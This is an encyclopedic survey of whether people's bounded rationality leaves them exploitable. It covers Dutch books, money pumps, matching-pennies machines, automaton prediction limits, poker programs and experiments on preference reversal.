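# Does bounded rationality leave people exploitable by adversaries who can model them far better?

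## What it means for a limited mind to be exploitable

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, time, memory and computation. People make all their decisions under these limits. A shopper does not compare every product on the market, and an investor does not work out the odds of every possible future. People rely on heuristics, which are simple rules for judging or choosing that use only part of the available information. These rules sometimes produce biases, which are errors in a predictable direction. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long asked whether such errors make people exploitable by an adversary, meaning a party that gains from a person's loss and has some control over the options, prices or information the person meets. A bookmaker, a lender, an online shop or a computer program can be an adversary.

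### Simon's limited chooser

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a replacement for the "economic man" of textbook theory. Economic man lists every option, every outcome that might follow from it, and each outcome's probability and value to him. He then picks the option *a* with the highest expected payoff, the sum of *P*ₐ(*s*) × *V*(*s*) over all outcomes *s*. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these computations in a choice of any complexity. He named his alternative "bounded rationality" two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

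Simon's chooser counts an outcome as satisfactory if it reaches an *aspiration level*. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, a procedure now known as satisficing. Simon tried a rule of this sort on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where the next sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

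Simon's everyday example is a man selling a house. The seller sets a minimum price, say $15,000, and waits for an offer above it. A perfect reasoner would calculate that price. In an appendix, Simon shows that the best price on any given day equals what the seller can expect to get if he refuses that day's offers and keeps choosing well afterwards. Calculating this requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. The ordinary seller instead starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts until he gets an offer he can take.

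Whether this is a good way to sell a house depends on the buyers. Simon left the environment of choice to a second paper, which appeared in 1956. The organism he describes there has "neither the senses nor the wits" to find an optimal path, in a passage quoted by Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), and looks for a path that meets all its needs at some set level. Simon's later summary of the paper, which Collins (2012), in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, reproduces, was that fairly simple choice mechanisms could keep such an organism alive in an uncertain world. They can do so because the world has regularities that make simple rules work, so nobody can judge a decision rule without looking at the environment in which it operates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a comparison with feeding birds. Where plants teem with insects and few are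 in the air, a bird does well to pick them off the leaves and badly to hunt them in flight. (Psychologists later built a defence of heuristics on this idea.)

In Simon's model of a house sale, offers follow a probability distribution, and no buyer knows how the seller decides. Suppose one buyer does know. He would pay up to $25,000, but he has worked out that this seller accepts anything above $15,000, so he offers $15,100. If he can also arrange a run of low bids beforehand, he may do even better, because disappointing offers lower the seller's aspiration level, the lowest price the seller will accept.

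The order of the offers also matters. Simon remarked that it is very hard to predict which of several winning moves a chess player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which the player will examine them. When options arrive in a fixed sequence, as offers for a house do, the rule "take the first satisfactory one" gives a definite prediction. A buyer who controls the sequence therefore knows which offer the seller will accept and can decide when the seller sees it.

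### Modelling power and exploitability

This buyer's advantage is *modelling power*, meaning how accurately one party can predict what another will do, including in situations not yet observed. Predicting behaviour in new situations is harder. A record of past behaviour may be enough to predict that a customer will buy the same coffee tomorrow, but an adversary who designs a new offer has to predict how the customer will respond to something they have never seen.

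Modelling power is easily confused with better information about the world and with greater bargaining power. A house buyer who has heard that the city will build a railway station next door has better information, though he may know nothing about the seller. A buyer has greater bargaining power if he is the only one in town and the seller must leave by Friday. Publishing the railway plan would end the first advantage, and a rival bidder would weaken the second. A buyer with modelling power might know that the seller gives way after a third low offer, and giving the seller more facts about the house would not change that behaviour. In real dealings these advantages usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much of a loss comes from prediction alone.

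A person's *exploitability* is how much more an adversary can gain from them than from someone who makes no mistakes. It equals *G*(*x*) − *G*\*, where *G*(*x*) is the most the adversary can gain from person *x* and *G*\* is the most it can gain from a faultless person. In the house example, the buyer values the house at $25,000. If a faultless seller in the same market would hold out for $18,000, the buyer gains almost $7,000 from that seller and almost $10,000 from the satisficing one. The satisficing seller's exploitability is only the difference, about $3,000, because the buyer would have gained the other $7,000 even from a faultless seller.

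A person can make errors without being exploitable in any lasting way. If someone guesses the value of old furniture too high one day and too low the next, a dealer cannot plan around the errors. A dealer who knows furniture can still wait for a day when the price is too low, but his advantage then comes from knowing what the furniture is worth, rather than from predicting the person's errors. A man who always believes he will finish painting the fence by Sunday makes a predictable error, but usually nobody profits from it. If a tool-hire shop learns this about him and sells him a cheap weekend rate with steep late fees, it exploits him once. After the first bill, he may grow wiser, borrow tools from a neighbour, or find a shop with fairer terms.

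*Structural vulnerability* is a much stronger notion. It means exploitability that follows from the limits of human thinking themselves and survives learning, competition and the option to walk away. A claim that people are vulnerable in this way has to meet four conditions:

1. People's errors are systematic, so that they lean the same way in similar situations.
2. The adversary can predict those errors before they happen.
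3. The adversary controls terms, such as prices, the range of options or their order, that turn the errors into its own gain.
4. The loss persists despite learning, exit, competition and law.

The tool-hire shop meets the conditions on error, prediction and control if it knows its customer well enough. It may still be unable to keep taking the customer's money, and one successful trick doesn't show that it can. An adversary can profit without predicting every move, as long as it is right often enough and the scheme costs little enough to run.

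### The Dutch book

Two classical arguments connect irrationality to losing money. Both concern *coherence*, the consistency of beliefs or preferences with logic, probability theory or the axioms of choice. The older one uses the Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee one side a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "incoherent" if they allow such a set of bets.

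The argument treats a degree of belief as a fair price for a bet. Someone who believes a statement to degree *q* should be willing to buy or sell, for *q* dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose a person gives "it will rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.51 and "it will not rain tomorrow" also 0.51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same two numbers to show how a bookmaker can profit. He sells her both tickets for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses two cents whatever the weather. With tickets worth $1,000, she loses $20. If her two probabilities were 0.49 each, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for 98 cents and collect the dollar himself.

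Each bet looks fair to the bettor, and the loss comes only from the combination. The general theorem is that whenever a set of betting prices violates the basic axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices (within certain restrictions on the bets) can guarantee a loss.

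A person who is protected against a guaranteed loss can still accept bets that lose money on average. Someone who thinks a fair coin will land heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1 has coherent beliefs, but she will pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and is worth 50 cents on average. A bettor who knows the coin is fair can profit from her by knowing what price she will pay, without knowing how she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coherence standards, which concern whether judgements fit together, from accuracy standards, which concern whether they are correct, and a person can meet either one without the other.

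The theorem also doesn't establish whether the incoherent person will ever lose money. She can refuse to bet, and she may never meet a clever bookmaker. The same bets taken in the opposite direction would guarantee her a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a bookmaker may be unable to find the winning combination if it depends on a very complicated logical truth. But incoherence can bankrupt her if she has to post odds and a bookmaker out for profit may choose the size and direction of every bet. The Dutch book therefore proves that someone who knows her prices and can set the bets could guarantee her a loss, but it gives no reason to think that such a bookmaker exists or that she would bet with him again.

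### The money pump

The money pump, which dates from the 1950s, is a series of trades that leaves a person with inconsistent preferences poorer and with nothing to show for it, even though she finds each trade acceptable. In the standard case her preferences form a cycle, so that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A cycle of preferences can come from an ordinary limit of perception. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she ranks one lump above two and two above three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

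Gustafsson sets his example of a money pump in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship, contract A, and the dean has heard about her preferences between the jobs. He charges her $20 each time she exchanges one contract for another.

| Trade | Contract given up | Contract received | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: full professor, $5,000 | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | Much higher pay | $20 |
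| 2 | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | B: associate professor, $5,500 | More prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| 3 | B: associate professor, $5,500 | A: full professor, $5,000 | More prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

After three trades she holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

This version works only if she treats each offer as though it were the last. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and can predict her own choices. She sees that once she holds B she will pay to get A, so accepting B would leave her with A after paying $60 in total. She would rather stop at C, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a job she prefers to the one she had. Philosophers call reasoning from the last choice to the first *backward induction*.

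Gustafsson responds with a different sequence of offers, which works even against someone who plans ahead. With the same three contracts, the dean first asks for $20 to let her keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that, C for A. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. She prefers A to B by at least $20, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but given her preferences, she would not have carried out that plan. If the cycle survives small, equal improvements to every option, a longer sequence can make her pay more than $1,000,000.

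She could escape even this pump by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to it. Gustafsson rejects this reply as a defence of cyclic preferences, but a person who does keep such a resolution pays nothing. The pump also needs preferences that stay fixed from the first offer to the last, and a real candidate might change her mind about the jobs when she notices the dean asking for money a third time.

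Gustafsson is asking whether cyclic preferences are irrational. He requires the candidate to know the whole scheme in advance, because being exploited by someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. The simpler money pump, in which the dean foresees her choices and she does not, is still relevant to whether people are exploitable. Her loss in that case depends on the dean having a better model of her than she has of herself, and backward induction protects her by letting her foresee her choices too.

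Either way, the argument proves that a person with cyclic preferences can lose money to someone who knows those preferences and can set the trades. In the story, the dean has heard what she likes and controls the contracts, and she has no other university to go to. In the 1970s, experimenters began testing whether real people keep paying when someone offers them such trades.

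## Games against an opponent who predicts you, from 1953

The bookmaker and the dean profit because they know in advance which offers a person will accept, but each also has to put together the right series of bets or trades. In matching pennies, also called odds and evens, a player can gain an advantage only by predicting what the other will do next. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show their coins. One player, the predictor, wins $1 if the coins match, and the other wins $1 if they differ.

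### The minimax guarantee

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers every two-player game with finitely many moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the players may choose their moves at random, each such game has a *value*, an average payoff that each side can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

The value of matching pennies is zero. Suppose a person plays heads with probability *p* and the predictor plays heads with probability *q*. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so her average gain per round, in dollars, is −(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). If *p* is 0.5, the first bracket is zero and she breaks even on average for every value of *q*. Even if the predictor has studied her for years and knows that she is tossing a fair coin, he gains no advantage unless he can see how it lands. If she followed a fixed pattern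 that he knew, he would win every round. Randomising therefore raises the average payoff she can guarantee from −$1 to zero.

If she plays heads 60% of the time, a predictor who knows this can play heads every time. He wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, so she loses an average of 20 cents per round. Her exploitability is 0.2 of the stake, because he would gain nothing on average from a faultless player. In general, an opponent who predicts with accuracy *a* gains an average of *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1, of the stake per round. He gains 10 cents per dollar staked at 55% accuracy and 50 cents at 75%.

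Playing heads and tails equally often is not enough, because each move also has to be independent of everything that came before. A player who plays each half the time but switches after 60% of rounds loses the same 20 cents to a predictor who always bets on a switch.

A player who plays randomly also gives up the chance to profit from an opponent's mistakes. To profit from them, she has to spot them and then lean towards one move, which makes her exploitable in turn. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) points out that it is easy not to lose at this game, but recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

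### Two machines at Bell Labs

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, each built a machine at Bell Labs to play matching pennies against people. Hagelbarger's 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents his as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which might be useful to a telephone industry serving large numbers of people with changing needs. Shannon described his own in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". In the passage quoted by LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, he remarks that its method is nearer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to von Neumann's. (In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins at odds and evens by judging how clever each opponent is.)

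*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes both designs. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its move, and whether it had won or lost the last round. For each situation it kept a counter, which went up by one when repeating its move would have won and down by one when changing would have won. Because the counter stopped at −3 and +3, old evidence soon lost its influence.

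The machine also stored whether it had won on the last two occasions in each situation. After two wins it always followed the counter, and after one win it did so with odds of three to one. After two losses it chose at random, which protected it against a player who had found its pattern.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). At a stake of $1 per round, it would have gained an average of about 6.5 cents per round. The edge is small, but a fair coin would produce one this large over so many rounds less than once in a billion tries.

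Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and tracked the person's habits instead of its own results. It used the same kind of eight situations, seen from the player's side. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes one from the memo: "The player loses, plays differently, and wins." For each situation, the machine stored whether the player had repeated or changed their choice the last two times. If both responses were the same, it predicted that response again, and otherwise it guessed at random. This took 16 bits of memory in all. A book review in the South China Morning Post reports that the machine "beat all comers", while Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) reports that it beat everyone tested except Shannon himself.

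A player who knows the machine's rule and keeps track of its memory can beat it. Suppose she repeated her move the last two times a certain situation came up. The machine predicts another repeat, so she changes and is sure to win. Her last two responses now differ, so the next time the situation comes up, the machine guesses at random and she has an even chance. If she changes again then, the machine will predict a change the time after, and she can win for certain by repeating. Her rounds alternate between a sure win and an even chance, so she wins three-quarters of them on average. Few people could keep 16 bits up to date in their heads while playing, but the example shows that a predictor with a fixed rule can itself be exploited.

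When Bell Labs connected the two machines and let them play several thousand rounds, Shannon's smaller one won about 55–45. Breazu and colleagues simulated the match, and Shannon's machine won by an average of 55.8–44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds. After 50 rounds, Hagelbarger's machine was still ahead in three of the ten games, because neither machine's memory held enough to predict well. The researchers then wrote a program that searched the whole history of a game for earlier stretches resembling the last few rounds. It beat Shannon's machine 57.3–42.7 on average over 100 rounds.

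### How people fail to be random

People who try to be unpredictable still produce patterns, and psychologists had evidence of this before the machines existed. In 1937 an American radio programme invited listeners to receive random sequences by telepathy, and the psychologist Louis Goodfellow found he could predict their guesses (Poundstone, *You Don’t Need ESP to Predict Behavior*). Goodfellow also asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to make up five coin tosses, and 78% of them began with heads. Among the radio guesses, the pattern HHTHT turned up almost thirty times as often as TTTTT, though a fair coin produces both equally often.

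A predictor who bet on heads for that first toss would gain 56 cents per dollar bet, far more than Hagelbarger's machine, without knowing anything about the individual. But Goodfellow's volunteers had no opponent and no money at stake, so they had little reason to be careful.

Much of the pattern comes from switching too often. *The role of the working memory storage component* (2024) reviews experiments in which people judged series that switch 60% to 70% of the time to be more random than series that switch half the time. A player who switched that often to look random would lose 20 to 40 cents per round to an opponent who always bet on a switch. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* (2016) notes that people also produce longer patterns, which a model based only on the previous item misses. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, many players tend to stay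 with a move that has won and switch after a loss. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing the rewards altered how often people stayed after a win but not how often they switched after a loss.

Researchers disagree about whether these patterns follow from the limits of human thinking. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, trace them to a general way the mind estimates probabilities, which is to draw possibilities one after another, each close to the last. In their experiments, people made the same errors when producing random items from an uneven or newly learned distribution. If this explanation is right, the errors will be hard to train away.

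*Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?* (2017) reports contrary evidence. After experience with random sequences, participants in one condition lowered their switching rate to 50%, both in the sequences they produced and in those they judged random. The paper concludes that excessive switching comes from people's past experience and not from a limit on performance. People usually see short stretches of coin tosses, which switch more than people would expect from the long-run average. But a switching rate of 50% removes only the simplest pattern, and a program that looks further back may find others.

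Later programs have done better than the Bell Labs machines. Tian and colleagues based theirs on the idea that people reason in levels. A player at the lowest level assumes the opponent will repeat the last move. A player at the next level expects the opponent to think this way and picks the best response, and so on. The program estimated how likely each person was to move between levels after a win or a loss, and updated the estimate after every round. Even when the estimate left no doubt about a person's level, the program played the best response only about 95% of the time, which made its rule harder to detect.

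Thirty volunteers played 150 rounds against this program and another 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that the programs differed. The predicting program beat 27 of them, and its average winnings kept growing through the game. The random program's average stayed close to zero, as expected from the minimax theorem. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that also beat human players, by predicting the next move from a fixed number of recent ones.

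Professional athletes do much better than these volunteers. Tennis servers and footballers taking penalties also want to be unpredictable when they choose a direction. If both players mix their choices optimally, each direction succeeds equally often, since otherwise the server or kicker would gain by using the better one more. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) that championship tennis players won points at nearly equal rates when serving to either side, though they switched sides too often to be random. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied more than 1,400 penalty kicks. Scoring rates were close to equal across directions, and a player's earlier choices did not help predict the next one.

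These results suggest that some people can learn to randomise well enough, but those people had years of practice, a lot at stake and opponents who would exploit an obvious habit. The skill may also not carry over outside the sport. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found that professional footballers, poker players and bridge players strayed from minimax play in simple laboratory games.

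### How much stronger the predictor must be

Game theorists have asked how much more memory a predictor needs than the player it predicts. They usually model both as finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. An automaton's current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines its next state. The rule "play heads until it loses, then tails until it loses, then heads again" needs two states, and more states allow more complicated strategies.

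Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that if one player's automaton has *n* states and the other's has *n*², or even *n*¹⁰, the long-run average gain from the larger size shrinks to zero as *n* grows. A lasting advantage requires a number of states that grows exponentially with *n*. The 1991 working paper of the same title cites Simon's work on limited minds as a reason for studying the question.

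In the proof, the smaller player defends itself by tossing a coin *n* times before the game, writing down the results, and playing that list repeatedly, using one state for each position. A predictor with *Q* states must start each pass through the list in one of those *Q* states. For any given starting state, the chance that the predictor wins noticeably more than half the rounds against a random list falls exponentially as *n* grows. The chance that it does so from at least one of the *Q* states is at most *Q* times as large, so it also becomes negligible unless *Q* grows exponentially with *n*.

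With enough states, though, the predictor eventually wins every round. It can list every possible *n*-state player, assume its opponent is the first, and play perfectly against that player until it loses a round, then do the same with the second, and so on. The list is finite, with *n*²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ players at odds and evens, so the predictor must reach the right one.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, located the point at which prediction becomes nearly perfect, which in matching pennies is about 2ⁿ states. With 2.001ⁿ states the predictor wins almost every round, and with 1.999ⁿ it still comes close to doing so. How well it can do with, say, 1.5ⁿ states remained an open question.

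In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) asked how many states a single machine needs to win all but finitely many rounds against every *n*-state player. The answer is about 2ⁿ, multiplied by at most a polynomial in *n*. Makarov's machine needs far fewer states than the complete list requires because it doesn't have to identify the whole opponent. Once the machine is winning every round, how the opponent would have reacted to winning doesn't matter. The table gives the limits for small *n*, calculated from the formulas in Makarov's proofs.

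| Player's states (*n*) | Player's memory | Fewest states the predictor could need | States that are certainly enough | Memory for that many states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 12 | about 250,000 | 18 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 240 | about 86 million | 27 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 65,280 | about 440 billion | 39 bits |
| 32 | 5 bits | about 4.3 billion | about 6 × 10¹⁷ | 59 bits |

For a player with eight states, working through the complete list would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ states.

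The last column matters for people because a machine with *b* bits of memory has 2ᵇ states. Suppose a person can keep track of seven yes-or-no facts about a game, which gives her 128 states. A machine that is certain to beat every such player needs at least about 3 × 10³⁸ states, but Makarov's construction needs only 164 bits of memory, or about 21 bytes. Any phone has billions of times as much.

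Time is a more serious obstacle, because a machine that tests its guesses one by one could go on losing for longer than any game could last. A predictor that can remember the whole history of play learns much faster. According to Neyman and Spencer, it succeeds once the number of rounds is much larger than *n* log *n*. For 128 states, *n* log *n* is about 900 using base-2 logarithms, but the theorem concerns large *n* and gives no exact number of rounds.

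Both obstacles assume that the predictor must beat every possible player, including one who has drawn a list at random. People play in only a small part of the possible ways, and that part is known in advance, which is why Shannon could beat them with 16 bits. The exponential barrier protects a person with a small memory only if she can randomise. If she can toss a fresh coin every round, she doesn't need the barrier, because the minimax theorem already protects her from a predictor of any size.

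A player who has a coin and thinks to use it can therefore remove the predictor's advantage in matching pennies, so the loss is not structural for that player. Few dealings outside games offer such an easy defense. A borrower who chooses between two loans by tossing a coin becomes unpredictable but may still get the worse loan.

### Poker without a model of the opponent

Poker programs show that a machine can beat people without predicting them. In 2015 professionals defeated a program called Claudico. One of them, Doug Polk, was $400,368 ahead after the first week, but his lead had shrunk by nearly half by the end, according to The Robot Report. Claudico sometimes bet $19,000 to win a $700 pot. After the match, one professional expected a computer to beat the top players within one to three years.

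In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Libratus worked out an approximation of unexploitable play, mainly by playing against itself. It used the professionals' bets only to find and repair gaps in its own strategy overnight, not to model each opponent's habits.

In matching pennies such a strategy would only have broken even. But in poker many choices, such as calling a large bet with too weak a hand, lose money on average even against an opponent who never adapts. The program won because the professionals made mistakes of this kind. In 2019 its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where the minimax theorem gives no guarantee. Neither program adapted to its opponents' tendencies, so an opponent who also modelled the professionals could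 have won at least as much from them.

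## Testing whether inconsistent choosers can be drained of money, from 1971

The poker professionals lost through mistakes that cost money even against an opponent who never adapts. In the 1970s psychologists found regular mistakes in everyday judgement too. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who did the best-known work, traced six biases to a single heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. People who judge this way pay too little attention to sample size, for example, or to how common something was in the first place. In later experiments, with suitably chosen descriptions, most people rated "A and B" as more probable than A alone, which it cannot be. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep", a phrase that Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig quote in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016).

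An adversary can base a plan on errors that most people make in the same direction. The few researchers who tested whether anyone could make money from such errors mostly studied one bias, preference reversal. A person shows it when she chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the gamble she rejected.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets and asked them to choose one from each pair. In one pair, the "P-bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$-bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94, but the P-bet has better odds and the $-bet has a bigger prize. About an hour later, the students saw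 each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it if they owned it.

Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the $-bet in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet. Only 29 ever put a higher price on the P-bet after choosing the $-bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little to allow for the chance of losing. When people choose between two bets, they can compare the odds directly and give them more weight. On average, the students priced the $-bets $3.56 above what they were worth and the P-bets 7 cents below.

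Of all the students' answers, 42.5% showed the expected kind of reversal and 3.1% showed the opposite kind. Careless answers would also produce some reversals, but both kinds would be equally common under the version of that explanation that came closest to fitting the results.

Fourteen more students then played for real money, with a roulette wheel to settle the bets. To get honest prices, the experimenters also used the wheel to produce a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the player's stated price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he played it. A player did best by stating exactly what the bet was worth to him, because overstating could make him miss an offer he would have liked and understating could make him sell for too little. Even after long instructions and several chances to reconsider, 11 of the 14 reversed at least some of their preferences.

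Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas and reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972, published in a journal in 1973). Over ten weeks, 44 people completed 53 games with their own money. They included seven Las Vegas dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Each player bought 250 chips and chose a value for each chip of up to $5, though nobody went above 25 cents. After choosing a P-bet, players put a higher price on the $-bet 81% of the time, but after choosing a $-bet, they put a higher price on the P-bet only 10% of the time.

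The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. For these bets the bias reversed, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. Players started from the large possible loss and offered too much to get rid of the $-bet. This rules out the idea that players named high prices just to keep more bets to play. Players lost an average of $2.36 per game, but these losses did not come from a money pump, because the dealer took his offers from the roulette wheel and never tried to exploit anyone's prices.

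Economists were suspicious of these findings, and Grether and Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals survived their changes of method, as Collins and James (2015) note, and real payments did little to reduce them. But Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals* (2010), reanalysed the existing data and found that choices and prices agreed better when the payment scheme rewarded honest answers. Under those schemes, stable preferences plus random error could explain the results as well as any model. If they are right, such incentives turn much of the bias into noise, which is harder for an adversary to plan around. However, the casino game also rewarded honest prices, and its reversals were still very lopsided.

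### Making people go through with the trades

Arkes and colleagues give an example of how a trader could profit from a reversal. A woman would rather play ticket A than ticket B, but she says she would sell A for $3 and B for $5. She starts with $2. The trader sells her B for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. She then swaps B for A, because she prefers A, and the trader buys A back for $3. She ends with no tickets and no money, and the trader has gained $2, the difference between her two prices.

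Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had played for real money and reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after the researchers explained a pump like this. The other two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also left a transcript of one of these interviews. The student had chosen the P-bet over the $-bet all three times, but he priced the P-bet at 400 points and the $-bet at 550. Lichtenstein sold him the $-bet for 550 points, swapped it for the P-bet and bought that back for 401. "I'm losing money," the student said after the swap, and once he was 149 points down he asked how many times they were going to do this. He still said he would be happier playing the P-bet, and he thought that cutting his price for the $-bet to 399 would only make him "look rational". His preferences remained inconsistent,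 but he noticed the loss straight away and could have stopped trading without changing them.

Four teams made people carry out such trades and measured what happened next. They were Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*; Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*; Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*; and Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*. The table gives their results as Arkes and colleagues report them.

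| Experiment | Before the trades | After the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues (1985) | Few reversals | Just as many, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, at most two trades | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 reversals | 1 reversal, after three trades |
| Cherry and colleagues | 33% of choices reversed | Half that rate after three rounds, under 5% after nine |
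| Cherry and Shogren | 54 participants | Only 2 still reversing after three rounds |

People also applied the lesson to other bets. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Chu and Chu's participants avoided the trap with pairs of bets on which they had never lost money. In Cherry and colleagues' experiment, the effect extended to hypothetical lotteries with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren got similar results by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples, without taking their money. Participants mostly corrected themselves by lowering their price for the $-bet.

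### What the research had left untested

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that incoherent people lose money outside these four experiments. None of the 107 articles they found on cyclic preferences and either money pumps or Dutch books showed a person repeatedly losing money because of a preference cycle. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversal and the rule it violates, only the four in the table tested whether reversals cost anything. They also found little evidence of losses from other kinds of incoherence. Hundreds of studies show that people's choices depend on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss, but the only evidence that this leaves them worse off came from a few negotiation exercises, some of which counted towards business students' grades.

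In 2011 one of the three asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, but only one seemed relevant. Its participants had placed hypothetical bets as if "A and B" were more likely than A. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs, but neither experiment tested whether people would keep betting this way after someone exploited them.

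Arkes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson with more than 800 people and 72 decision problems. People whose choices were inconsistent over time, or broke the rules of expected utility, earned more on average than the others. A separate study of 125 academics, most of them economists, found no correlation between the consistency and the accuracy of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening. A person can therefore make her beliefs more consistent without making better decisions. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, later took the argument further and attacked his field's view that biases are harmful in real life and as persistent as visual illusions.

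The review is good evidence against the idea that an incoherent person will keep paying for the same mistake until she has nothing left, but much weaker evidence that incoherence does little harm. Arkes and colleagues grant that finding no proof of harm does not show there is none. Most researchers had never looked for it, perhaps because they thought it was obvious. Some may have looked, found none and been unable to publish. Nearly all the direct evidence on learning comes from four lottery experiments, in which the experimenters took people's money openly and then gave them another turn.

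### How an adversary could avoid teaching its victims

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary life from those four experiments. A clear loss is easy to learn from when it comes a few minutes after the choice that caused it, but they argue that people outside the laboratory usually meet such transparent pumping only in confidence tricks. People probably avoid those tricks by following a simple rule, such as ignoring strangers who turn up at the door with an offer, rather than by having consistent preferences. Professional traders do exploit inconsistent prices in financial markets, but ordinary consumers feel the effects only indirectly.

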